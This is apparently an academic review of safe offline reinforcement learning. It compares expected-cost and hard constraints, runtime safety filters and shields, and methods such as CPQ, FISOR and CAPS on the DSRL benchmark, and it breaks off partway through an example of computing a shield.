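# Runtime safety filters and training-dependent safety guarantees in offline reinforcement learning

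## Offline reinforcement learning, constraints and safety filters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions, each of which changes the situation in which the next is made. In the usual, online form, the program learns by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, the program trains on a fixed record of decisions that someone or something else made, such as the treatment charts of an intensive care unit, and does not act until training is over. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, name healthcare, driving, robotics and education as fields where collecting new experience is expensive or dangerous.

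Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) point out in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that training on records harms nobody, because the program never interacts with the real environment. The risk comes with deployment. Engineers can contain it by training the program to respect safety limits and relying on how well it learned them. They can also put a safety filter, a separate check that blocks individual bad actions, between the program and the world. The two approaches support quite different guarantees.

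### States, actions and the fixed dataset

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in a state $s$. In a drug-dosing problem the state might hold a patient's blood pressure, heart rate and laboratory values. The program picks an action $a$, say the dose for the next hour. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$, and the program receives a reward $r(s,a)$, a number that its designers chose to express what they want. A policy $\pi$ is the rule that chooses the actions: $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the path it takes is a trajectory $\tau$. The usual aim is the policy with the largest expected total reward,

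$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less.

An offline learner gets only a dataset of records $(s, a, s', r)$. The behaviour policy, $\pi_\beta$, is whoever or whatever made the recorded decisions. For hospital data, this is the combined habit of every clinician on the charts, and it may be impossible to write down. The learned policy is supposed to do better than $\pi_\beta$, so it must sometimes act differently. This difference causes what Levine and colleagues call distributional shift, one of the central difficulties of the field.

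### Why learned policies drift away from the data

Most methods learn a critic, an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward that follows action $a$ in state $s$. A common way to train it is to push each estimate towards the recorded reward plus the best estimate available one step later:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

The reward $r$ and the next state $s'$ come from the dataset, but the action $a'$ comes from a maximum over every action available in $s'$, including those that nobody took there. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls the resulting mistake extrapolation error, and states that the estimate may be arbitrarily bad when the dataset contains too little data near the pair $(s',a')$.

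Errors of this kind don't average out, because training tends to select the overestimates. Suppose that in some state clinicians only ever used two of ten possible doses. The critic's estimates for those two are roughly right, but its estimates for the other eight are guesses, some too high and some too low. A maximum over all ten tends to pick out the highest guess, and that inflated number becomes the training target for the state before, then for the state before that. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same problem, in which uncertainty is larger on unfamiliar actions and the errors they introduce accumulate through the updates. An offline learner can't correct the estimate by trying the overrated dose and seeing a poor result, as an online learner would.

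The drift can be extreme. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) compared the size of recorded actions with the size of actions chosen by a policy that simply maximises the learned critic. Recorded actions averaged about 0.6 to 0.8 of the largest possible size. The maximising policy almost always chose actions at the edge of the permitted range, even with layer normalisation, a standard method for stabilising neural networks. A policy that acts differently from the recorded data also reaches different states, where the critic may have been trained on even less data.

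Safety methods often train another critic on the same records to estimate future cost. The selection problem then makes the policy less safe, because a policy trained to seek high reward among actions of low estimated cost will favour actions whose cost the critic has underestimated. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses an asymmetric training loss to discourage such underestimates. Data from careful clinicians can make the problem worse, because their charts contain few overdoses and so give the cost critic the fewest examples of the actions it most needs to rate correctly.

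A common remedy is to keep the learned policy $\pi$ close to $\pi_\beta$, the policy that produced the data. Koirala and colleagues write this as $D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta) \le \varepsilon$, which limits how much the two policies' probability distributions differ. The limit makes unfamiliar actions less likely but does not protect against dangerous behavior already in the data.

### Limits on the average and limits at every step

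To state a safety requirement, designers usually add a cost $c(s,a) \ge 0$. In the simplest case the cost is 1 at a step that violates a rule and 0 elsewhere, and the total over an episode, $C(\tau) = \sum_t c(s_t,a_t)$, counts violations. An expected-cost constraint limits the average of that total to a budget $d$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[C(\tau)] \le d.$$

A hard constraint must hold at every step of every episode. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, write it with a failure set $\mathcal{F}$, the states that the system must never enter:

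$$\Pr[\,s_t \notin \mathcal{F} \text{ for all } t\,] = 1.$$

Suppose two policies each have a budget of one violation per episode. Policy A commits exactly one violation in every episode, while Policy B commits none in 99 out of 100 episodes and 100 violations in the remaining one.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average violations per episode | 1 | 1 |
| Episodes with at least one violation | 100% | 1% |
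| Violations in the worst episode | 1 | 100 |
| Average over the worst 10% of episodes | 1 | 10 |

Suppose a violation is one reading of dangerously low blood pressure, and the budget is an average of one violation per patient. Under policy A, every patient has one such reading. Under policy B, 99 out of 100 patients have none and the other has 100. Both policies meet the budget exactly, so the expected-cost constraint does not distinguish between them.

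Other constraints do distinguish between the two policies, but which one passes depends on the constraint. A chance constraint caps the probability that an episode contains any violation. With a cap of 5%, policy B passes and policy A fails. If the rule is instead that no episode may exceed a total of one, policy A passes and policy B fails. Both policies fail the hard constraint.

Wachi and colleagues, who catalogue seven such formulations, also state that the probability of at least one violation never exceeds the expected number of violations. A budget of 0.01 per episode therefore limits the probability of a violation in an episode to 1%. A budget of 1 gives no useful limit, because no probability exceeds 1. When the budget is exactly zero, the expected-cost constraint becomes a hard constraint, and Oh and colleagues describe their problem as that limiting case.

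A constraint on expected total cost also allows low cost at one step to offset excess cost at another. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) notes that a step-wise constraint prevents this. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) adds that the expected total averages over all starting states as well as all trajectories. In a hospital, the violations could fall entirely on patients who arrive with failing kidneys while the average stays within the limit.

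A policy can meet its cost budget on average and still far exceed it in its worst episodes. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) ran the finished policies of five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks, with 100 episodes per training run and a cost budget of 25. On the one task where they tested all five, constrained policy optimisation, a well-known method, met the budget with an average cost of 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. It was also nearly useless at the task, with a return of 2.9, while three rivals scored about 25 but exceeded the budget, with average costs of 47 to 52. No algorithm kept its worst tenth within budget on any of the three navigation tasks. On two simulated running tasks, however, several methods did so without losing return, so the size of the gap also depends on the task. All of these policies learned online,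 and each figure comes from only a handful of training runs. But offline methods mostly use the same constraint, and offline training adds critic errors.

Constraints on expected cost are popular largely because they are convenient. Expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so the same methods can estimate both. Many algorithms maximise $J(\pi) - \lambda(\mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] - d)$ and raise the penalty weight $\lambda$ during training as long as the estimated average cost exceeds the budget $d$. This objective would penalise policies A and B equally. Wachi and colleagues list six offline methods in their table of representative work. All six limit an expectation, and five of them limit the expected total cost.

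### Safety filters

A safety filter checks each proposed action at decision time and changes any action that fails. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) describes the check as a function $\varphi(s,a)$ that returns 1 when it can verify action $a$ as safe in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. Filters differ in when they intervene.

Replacement acts after the policy has chosen. If $\varphi(s,a)=1$, the system carries out $a$. If not, it carries out a fallback action, such as braking a car or landing a drone. Masking acts before the choice. The filter strikes out every action that fails the check, and the policy chooses among the rest with rescaled probabilities:

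$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \varphi(s,a')\,\pi(a' \mid s)}.$$

In the shielding literature, a shield is a safety filter that engineers compute on a finite-state model and that lists the allowed actions in each state. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to use one. Pre-shielding lets the agent choose only from the allowed actions, while post-shielding checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it isn't allowed. A variant of replacement, called projection, substitutes the nearest allowed action.

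Suppose a policy chooses among four doses, and the filter rejects the high one. The percentages below are the chances that the patient receives each dose.

| | None | Low | Medium | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy without a filter | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Masking | 17 | 33 | 50 | 0 |
| Replacement, with no drug as the fallback | 50 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| Projection to the nearest allowed dose | 10 | 20 | 70 | 0 |

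No patient gets the high dose in any of the three cases. By the standard of the check, all three are equally safe, provided the fallback also passes it. But the treatments differ. Half of the patients get no drug under replacement, and seven in ten get the medium dose under projection. Filtering changes the trained policy, so a performance estimate for the unfiltered policy does not apply to the filtered one.

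Checking only the next moment is not enough, because a fast car two metres from a wall has hit nothing yet but can no longer avoid a crash. Exact filters therefore rely on an invariant safe set, a set of states in which some available action always keeps the system inside the set. The filter allows an action only if every state it might lead to is in the set. Krasowski and colleagues show by induction that a system which starts in such a set always has a safe action left. The set already accounts for later steps, and computing it requires a model of the world.

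An exact filter may reject safe actions because it cannot verify them, but it never accepts an unsafe one. This guarantee holds only while the model covers everything the real system can do. A filter learned from data can both reject safe actions and accept unsafe ones.

### Three questions for any guarantee

"Safe with 99% probability" can mean several things. To interpret such a guarantee, we need to know which event it excludes, with what probability, over which source of randomness, and under what assumptions.

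The event matters because a small risk per step can add up to a large risk per episode. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a violation, an episode of 100 steps has about a 63% chance of at least one. A limit on the average number of violations does not rule out any particular event, as the example of policies A and B showed.

The probability in a safety guarantee can refer to chance across patients or across datasets. A 99% guarantee about patients means that 99 in 100 come through without a violation. For a learned filter, 99% may instead mean that if a hospital could collect its data afresh 100 times, about 99 of the resulting filters would work as promised. The hospital has only one dataset, and if that dataset produced a faulty filter, the filter may fail for many patients. These failures would not average out as the hospital treated more patients.

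Guarantees for exact filters typically require that the system starts in a safe state and that the model covers the real dynamics. Oh and colleagues also assume that the dynamics do not change over time. Learned components add the requirement that their estimates are accurate enough, and a safety guarantee that depends on this requirement is training-dependent.

### Every policy, or the trained one

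Guarantees also differ in which policies they cover. Oh and colleagues prove that if the filter is perfect and the system starts in the safe set, it stays there under any sequence of policies produced by any learning algorithm. The proof makes no assumptions about the policy, so it also covers a half-trained network, a network with a programming error, and a policy that picks actions at random. Engineers can therefore retrain the policy on new data without revising the safety argument.

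A constraint learned in training supports a narrower claim. Koirala and colleagues use a learned cost critic to search for a policy whose expected cost stays under a threshold. Any resulting assurance applies only to the policy this procedure returns. Retraining with a new dataset, or even just a new random seed, gives a new policy whose safety must be established again.

A safety claim that covers every policy can still depend on training. If engineers learn the filter's safe set from data, the filter will treat all policies alike, but it will protect none of them where the learned set is wrong. The claim then depends on how the filter was trained instead of how the policy was trained. This can be an improvement, since a filter may be simpler to learn and test than a policy, but it has to be shown case by case. The claim also does not cover performance, since a filter can keep a useless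 policy safe indefinitely.

### Policy, model and specification

A filtered system can have three separate faults. The policy can propose bad actions. The filter's model can mispredict where an action leads. The constraint specification, the written or coded list of states and actions that count as unsafe, can omit a hazard.

Filters are designed to handle unsafe actions that a policy proposes, but they cannot correct a wrong model. Koenighofer and colleagues warn that a shield will not keep the system out of a problematic state if the model marks that state as harmless. They add that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly, so a filter can also fail because it has wrong information about the current state.

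A gap in the specification is harder to notice than either. In one of Koenighofer and colleagues' examples, the specification for a delivery drone is that it must not crash into a building. Even if the policy, the model and the proof were all correct, a drone could satisfy that rule on every flight and still hit a power line.

A bad policy, a wrong model and a gap in the specification produce different monitoring data. When the policy is bad, the filter intervenes often, which is visible in the intervention log. When the model is wrong, violations of the listed rules occur despite the filter, and counting them reveals the problem. When the specification has a gap, the violation count can stay at zero while the harm continues, because evaluators count only violations of the same rules that the filter enforces.

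## Constraint-penalised Q-learning and its successors, where safety is learned in training

An exact filter needs an accurate model of the environment, and nobody has one for a hospital ward or a busy shipping lane. Recorded data may still show which actions broke a rule, so a program can learn about safety from that data. Constraint-penalised Q-learning (CPQ) was an early method of this kind, and later papers use it as a baseline.

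### The problem with mixed data

In *Constraints Penalized Q-Learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) argue that the obvious design sets two requirements that a policy may be unable to meet at once: limiting the cost critic's average estimate and staying close to the recorded behaviour.

Suppose half the training data comes from a slow, safe robot controller and half from a fast, unsafe one. A policy that stays close to this mixture will copy the unsafe controller about half the time. Engineers could delete the unsafe half, but they would lose the highest rewards and harmless stretches of fast movement. Constraint-penalised Q-learning (CPQ) drops the closeness requirement and instead treats actions unlike those in the data as unsafe.

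### CPQ step by step

Xu and colleagues first train a conditional variational autoencoder to recognise unfamiliar actions. This neural network compresses each recorded action into a short code, then reconstructs the action from the code and the state. Familiar actions have codes close to a standard bell curve. If an action's code is further from that curve than a chosen threshold, CPQ treats the action as out-of-distribution, meaning that it rarely or never appears in the dataset.

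Training then repeats three updates. The cost critic $Q_c$ comes first:

$$\min_{Q_c}\; \mathbb{E}\big[(Q_c - \mathcal{T}^{\pi} Q_c)^2\big] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\nu}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big].$$

The first term fits the critic to the records in the usual way, since $\mathcal{T}^{\pi} Q_c$ is the recorded cost plus the estimated cost from the next step on. The second term is subtracted, so minimising the loss raises the estimated cost of the out-of-distribution actions drawn from $\nu$. The weight $\alpha$ rises during training until those estimates exceed 1.5 times the cost limit $d$.

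Next comes the reward critic $Q_r$:

$$Q_r(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[\mathbf{1}(Q_c(s',a')\le d)\;Q_r(s',a')\big].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An action whose estimated cost exceeds the limit therefore adds nothing to the value of the preceding state, however high its estimated reward. The last update trains the policy to maximise the same product, $\mathbf{1}(Q_c(s,a)\le d)\,Q_r(s,a)$.

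Take a limit of 30 and four possible speeds for a robot:

| Speed | In the data | Estimated cost | Estimated reward | Score for the policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | Often | 12 | 40 | 40 |
| Brisk | Often | 28 | 60 | 60 |
| Fast | Often | 55 | 90 | 0 |
| Very fast | Almost never | 45, after the penalty | 120 | 0 |

The policy learns to move briskly. The penalty keeps it from choosing the very fast speed, whose reward estimate of 120 is mostly guesswork. But if the true cost of moving briskly is 40, the policy still chooses it, because training checked only the estimated cost of 28. The same error raises the reward estimates of earlier states that lead to brisk movement. After training, the policy runs without any further check.

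If every action in a state has an estimated cost above the limit, they all score zero, so training does not favour the least dangerous one.

### What the error bound depends on

Xu and colleagues prove two theorems. The first is that a large enough $\alpha$ raises the estimated cost of every out-of-distribution action to at least $d$. The proof assumes that each of these actions has a nonzero probability in the data, so it doesn't cover actions that are absent from the data.

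The second theorem concerns the finished policy. In the limit of many updates, for every state in the dataset,

$$\hat V_c(s)\le d \quad\text{and}\quad \big|V_r^*(s)-\hat V_r(s)\big| \le \frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^3}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}}+\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{g}\right)\sqrt{\delta}.$$

Here $V_r^*$ is the reward value of the best safe policy that the dataset supports, and $\hat V_r$ and $\hat V_c$ are the learned estimates of reward and cost. Two of the terms depend on training and data:

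- $\delta$ is the fitting error, a cap on the mean squared error of each critic update.
- $g$ measures data coverage. It is the lowest frequency with which the recorded behaviour visited any state that the new policy visits. If the new policy reaches a state that the data almost never contain, $g$ is close to zero and the bound becomes enormous.

The remaining quantity, $\varepsilon$, is the probability ratio below which an action counts as out-of-distribution. The stated theorem has $\varepsilon$ in its coverage term, but the appendix derives that term with $1-\varepsilon$ instead. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the stated term nearly vanishes while the derived term stays large, so the stated bound may be too optimistic about coverage.

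The bound is also very loose. Xu and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.995$ in their experiments, so with rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can earn a discounted total above 200. Even with a coverage term of zero, the bound exceeds 200 unless $\delta$ is below about 8 billionths. The bound shows what the error depends on but gives no useful figure for a trained network.

The half of the theorem's conclusion that matters more for safety is $\hat V_c(s)\le d$, which bounds only the critic's estimate of the cost. It follows almost directly from the last update, which favours actions whose estimated cost is at most $d$. The theorem does not bound the gap between estimated and true cost.

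In the original paper's tests on three simulated robots with a limit on motor torque, constraint-penalised Q-learning (CPQ) met the limit and achieved higher reward than the obvious design. Half of each dataset came from a safe controller and half from an unsafe one.

### The DSRL benchmark

Later papers mostly report results on DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), a public collection of recorded runs from simulators. The fullest tests use 38 tasks. Twenty-one come from Safety-Gymnasium, where simulated robots reach goals, press buttons or push objects near hazards, or run under a speed limit. Eight come from Bullet-Safety-Gym, where robots run between boundaries or circle inside a safe zone. The other nine are driving tasks from the MetaDrive simulator.

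Researchers train a policy on the records alone and then run it in the simulator. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the two scores as

$$\text{normalised reward}=\frac{R_\pi-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}},\qquad \text{normalised cost}=\frac{C_\pi}{d},$$

where $R_\pi$ and $C_\pi$ are the policy's total reward and cost, and $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest total rewards on the task. A policy counts as safe if its average normalised cost is at most 1.

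This tests an expected-cost constraint on a small sample, usually three training runs of 20 episodes each. Policy B from the earlier example, whose violations all fall in one episode out of 100, would have about a 55% chance of having no violations in 60 episodes.

CPQ did poorly on the benchmark. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) tested it on 26 tasks in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, with a cost limit of 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the others. It stayed within the limit on 13 tasks but earned almost no reward on them, with a normalised reward of at most 0.08. On one task in which a simulated car has to press buttons, CPQ's cost was 40 times the limit.

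### FISOR: learning where zero violations are possible

Zheng and colleagues' method, FISOR, aims for zero violations instead of a low average. It learns a feasible region, the set of states from which some policy can avoid every future violation. This region is a learned counterpart of the invariant safe set in an exact filter.

They start from a function $h(s)$ that is positive when state $s$ violates the constraint and zero or negative otherwise. The feasibility value of a state is

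$$V_h^*(s)=\min_{\pi}\max_{t}\,h(s_t).$$

The maximum is the value of $h$ at the worst moment of an episode, and the minimum is taken over policies to make that value as low as possible. If $V_h^*(s)\le 0$, some policy can keep the system safe from $s$ onwards. For the fast car two metres from the wall, $h$ is still negative but $V_h^*$ is already positive.

Taking the minimum over all actions would again favour untried actions whose values the critic wrongly estimates as low. FISOR therefore estimates the minimum from recorded actions alone, using a training loss that gives more weight to low values. Methods that learn barrier functions from offline data have the same aim but use a different kind of safety score.

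The policy then imitates a reweighted version of the data. Inside the estimated region, the weights are higher for recorded actions with high reward and zero for actions that the critic predicts will lead to a violation. Outside the region, the weights don't depend on reward and are higher for actions that reduce future violations. When Zheng and colleagues removed this recovery behaviour, normalised cost on one task rose from 0.58 to 6.53.

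FISOR also has a filter-like step. At decision time, it samples 16 candidate actions and executes the one with the lowest estimated danger. The learned critic provides these estimates, so this step doesn't catch the critic's errors.

FISOR kept its average cost under the limit on all 26 tasks. Zheng and colleagues warn that a small dataset could hurt the method's performance.

### CAPS: switching between policies at decision time

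CPQ and FISOR each train a single policy. In *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024) wanted to let engineers change the cost limit after training, for example for a crop-spraying drone whose battery charge differs from one flight to the next.

Their method, CAPS, trains at least two policies on the same data. In the main version, one maximises reward and ignores cost, while the other minimises cost and ignores reward. At each step, both propose an action. CAPS keeps a proposal $a$ if

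$$Q_c(s_t,a) + (\text{cost so far}) \le d,$$

and carries out the remaining proposal with the highest estimated reward. Here $Q_c$ estimates the total future cost of taking $a$ now and following the cautious policy afterwards. If neither proposal passes, CAPS takes the one with the lowest estimated cost.

CAPS resembles a safety filter with a fallback action whose parts are all learned in training. If $Q_c$ is too low for a dangerous action, CAPS allows it, and if $Q_c$ is too high everywhere, CAPS is overly conservative. Nobody has shown that the cautious policy can keep the system safe.

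An experiment in the same paper shows that the system depends on its critics. The researchers kept the switching rule but replaced the critics with ones trained by off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's performance from another policy's data. The new cost critic often estimated that both proposals would exceed the cost limit, so the system kept falling back on the lowest-cost action and earned much less reward.

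CAPS has a theorem too, and it assumes a perfect cost critic. Under that assumption, the expected cost of an episode of $T$ steps is at most

$$\max\{V_c(s_0),\,d\}+T\eta,$$

where $V_c(s_0)$ is the lowest cost achievable from the start. The number $\eta$ describes how unpredictable the environment is. It is the largest difference in lowest achievable future cost between two states that could follow the same action. In a fully predictable environment, $\eta$ is zero. In an episode of 1,000 steps, an $\eta$ of only 0.1 adds 100 to the bound.

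In the main benchmark test, CAPS was safe on 34 of 38 tasks and CPQ on 20. These counts use costs averaged over three limits (20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium, and 10, 20 and 40 elsewhere). Averaging made the result look better, since in a separate comparison at individual limits, CAPS was safe on 28 tasks at the tightest of the three settings and on 33 at each of the others. With the limits of 10 and 5 that Zheng and colleagues had used, it was safe on only 18.

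### Better budgets and better critics

The conference paper *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) addresses the unpredictability that adds $T\eta$ to the CAPS bound. Its method, budget-conditioned reachability, adds a running budget to the state the policy receives and allows only actions whose lowest achievable future cost fits within that budget.

Subtracting each cost from the budget as it occurs works in a predictable environment but can fail in an unpredictable one. Suppose the budget is 6, and an action costs nothing now but leads to an easy or a hard state with equal probability. Leaving out discounting, the budgets are:

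| Next state | Lowest achievable future cost | Budget after plain subtraction | Budget under the new rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Hard | 10 | 6 | 11 |

The action passes the check, because its lowest expected future cost is 5. With plain subtraction, the policy may then spend 6 in the easy state and has to spend at least 10 in the hard one, an average of 8. The new rule starts from the lowest achievable cost in each state and adds only the slack, $6-5=1$. The average is then exactly 6. With discounting, the update from budget $b$ to $b'$ is

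$$b' = V_c^*(s') + \frac{b-Q_c^*(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

Brahmanage and Kumar prove that any policy that always obeys the budget meets the overall limit on expected cost, provided that the limit is achievable. The proof uses the exact cost values $V_c^*$ and $Q_c^*$, but in practice they learn both from data, so the guarantee again depends on training. The practical algorithm trains the policy on examples that fit the budget and relies on the tendency of offline methods to stay near their data, rather than explicitly enforcing the budget. Its average cost was within the limit on all 38 benchmark tasks.

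Other recent work repairs weaknesses in the critics. Most cost critics discount future costs, while the benchmark counts every violation in full. With $\gamma=0.995$, a violation at step 500 counts for 8% of one at the start. *C2IQL* (Liu, Li and Zhang, 2025) trains an additional model to recover the undiscounted total from the discounted estimate, and also lets the policy adapt to different limits. The paper reports higher rewards than earlier methods on DSRL.

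Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, keep FISOR's feasible region but change how the policy learns from it. FISOR weights recorded actions by an exponential of their estimated advantage, so a modest overestimate can give one action a huge influence. Their method, FOCAL, instead adjusts the policy along the critic's gradient. They prove that the variance of its updates grows only linearly with the variance of the critic's error. FOCAL still filters candidate actions with learned critics at decision time. Keswani and colleagues report that it satisfied the cost limits on every DSRL task they evaluated.

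Chemingui and colleagues' 2025 method, O3SRL, returns to a simple penalty on cost. It runs an ordinary offline learner on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, while an algorithm for repeated choice keeps selecting $\lambda$ from a short list. They prove that the result approaches the best trade-off as training rounds increase, up to an error term for the offline learner. That term depends on the amount of data and how well the data cover good behaviour, so more rounds don't reduce it.

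### Theorems and benchmark "guarantees"

The abstract of the FISOR paper describes FISOR as the only method that can "guarantee safety satisfaction in all tasks". This claim rests on the benchmark table, not a theorem. Zheng and colleagues do prove results about exact feasibility values, but these don't establish that a network trained on finite data has found the correct feasible region.

FISOR aims for zero violations, but its benchmark results fall short of that. Its average cost was zero, to two decimal places, on 7 of the 26 tasks. On one task its cost averaged 8.9 per episode and still counted as safe because the limit was 10.

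Chemingui and colleagues (2025) then retested several methods on the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, with the same limit of 5 and the same number of training runs and episodes that Zheng and colleagues had used. The table shows the retest results beside the earlier counts of tasks with average cost within the limit.

| Method | Limits of 10 and 5 | Cost averaged over three limits | 2025 retest, limit of 5 |
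| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CPQ | 13 of 26 | 20 of 38 | 5 of 8 |
| FISOR | 26 of 26 | | 6 of 8 |
| CAPS | 18 of 38 | 34 of 38 | 6 of 8 |
| Budget-conditioned reachability | | 38 of 38 | |
| O3SRL | | | 8 of 8 |

FISOR exceeded the limit on two tasks that it had passed in its own paper. On one, in which a simulated drone runs between boundaries, its normalised cost rose from 0.55 to 2.52. CPQ's normalised cost changed even more, falling from 10.49 in the earlier test to 0.20 in the retest on a task with a running car. The algorithm, the task and the limit were the same each time, but the trained networks differed. A safety result for one trained policy may therefore be weak evidence about another policy trained with the same algorithm on the same task.

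Newer methods have mostly overtaken CPQ and FISOR on benchmarks. O3SRL earned more reward than FISOR on five of the six tasks where FISOR was safe in the retest, and budget-conditioned reachability has the best count on the full set. It is harder to say which of the newer methods is best, because the main comparisons for O3SRL leave out budget-conditioned reachability, and vice versa.

Averaging also hides failures in the newer perfect scores. On the drone task, O3SRL had a mean normalised cost of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 1.18 over three training runs. Because costs can't be negative, two runs must have had almost no violations and the third must have averaged about twice the limit. Budget-conditioned reachability averaged 0.77 on one navigation task with a standard deviation of 0.68, a spread too large for every result to have been within the limit. A hospital or a shipping company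 would deploy a single trained policy, which could be one that exceeds the limit.

### When the dataset holds few violations

All of these methods learn what is dangerous from recorded violations, and careful operators produce few of them. If a dataset contains no violations, every recorded cost is zero. CPQ's cost critic then learns to penalise only unfamiliar actions, and FISOR's feasible region includes every state in the data.

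Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* that data with no recorded violations can still contain states from which a violation is unavoidable. When engineers collect data with a robot, they may stop it just before it hits an obstacle. The last recorded state breaks no rule, but without the intervention the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle. A method trained on data with no violations will treat this state as safe.

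Their method, PROCO, generates the missing violations in simulation:

1. A large language model receives a written description of the safety rule and writes a cost function, a short program that labels states as safe or unsafe. Its instructions are to be stricter than the rule, so that states close to danger also count as unsafe.
2. PROCO tests the function on up to 100 recorded violations, if any exist, and requires it to catch all of them. It also checks what share of the safe data the function labels unsafe. If either test fails, the language model gets feedback and tries again.
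3. PROCO trains several models of the environment on the recorded data and uses them to simulate short continuations from recorded states, with some random noise in the actions. It keeps the continuations that contain a violation.
4. An existing safe offline method then learns from the recorded and simulated data together. For simulated steps, PROCO uses the most pessimistic prediction among its models.

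The strict cost function also labels the area around the obstacle as a violation, so a doomed state reaches a labelled violation sooner. This shortens the simulations, so they accumulate less model error. Xue and colleagues prove that their method recognises doomed states if violations follow within a fixed number of steps and the true environment always lies within the range of the learned models. They acknowledge that the second condition rarely holds, and they give a weaker bound that worsens with model error and with the number of steps to the violation.

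Adding PROCO to several existing methods reportedly reduced violations on Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with safety improvements of over 400% on datasets without violations. PROCO still has to predict crashes with models that have seen none. If the written rule omits a hazard, the cost function and simulated violations will probably omit it too, and without recorded violations PROCO has nothing to test the cost function against.

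### The case for learning safety in training

The strongest argument for CPQ, FISOR, CAPS and budget-conditioned reachability is that they need no model of the environment. They can be trained on logs that a ship operator or a hospital already has, and researchers have combined CPQ with another offline method to choose treatments for sepsis.

These methods can also trade reward against risk over a whole episode. Some effects, such as battery use and motor wear, are harmful only in total. A limit on each step would forbid a short burst of high power even when the rest of the journey uses little. A budget for the episode lets the policy use more power where the reward is greatest, and with CAPS or budget-conditioned reachability an operator can change the budget without retraining.

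Brahmanage and Kumar tested this trade-off on about two years of ship tracks from the Singapore Strait. The policy received a reward for reaching the destination and a safety cost of 1 for coming within 555 metres of another vessel. In the most congested scenarios, human captains had a close-encounter rate of 30%. Their learned policy had a rate of 26% and reached its destination 88% of the time. CAPS had a lower rate, 23%, but arrived only 73% of the time, and another method had a rate of 11% but never arrived. The other ships in the simulator replayed their recorded tracks and did not react to the ship being controlled, so these results may not hold in real traffic.

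## Shields and perfect filters built from a known model

CPQ, CAPS and their successors use recorded data to estimate which actions are dangerous. Engineers who have a model of the system can instead compute which actions are dangerous before any policy exists. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) did this for reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapting an earlier technique for enforcing rules on a running system.

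### Computing a shield for a water tank

One of their examples is a controller for a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the inlet valve is open. The heater's energy use depends on the water level, but the relationship isn't known in advance, so the program has to learn which levels use less energy. The safety rules are known from the start. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

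Engineers write these rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. The operator $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step" and $\mathbf{X}$ means "at the next step":

$$\mathbf{G}(\text{level}>0)\,\wedge\,\mathbf{G}(\text{level}<100)\,\wedge\,\mathbf{G}\big((\text{open}\wedge\mathbf{X}\,\text{closed})\to\mathbf{XX}\,\text{closed}\wedge\mathbf{XXX}\,\text{closed}\big).$$

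The last part means that if a valve is open now and closed one second later, it must stay closed for two more seconds. A fourth rule sets the same requirement for opening.

The engineers also need an abstraction, a coarse finite-state model of the tank. It has to cover the water level and the possible flows, but it can leave out the heater, which is irrelevant to the rules. It may include level and flow behaviour that the real tank never shows, but it must include all such behaviour that the tank can show.

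An algorithm then combines the rules and the abstraction into a safety game between two players. At each step, the environment player picks any behaviour that the abstraction allows, and the system player picks a valve setting. The system player wins if the play never breaks a rule. To find the states from which it can always win, the algorithm starts with all the safe states, $W_0$, and repeatedly removes those from which the environment player can force a loss:

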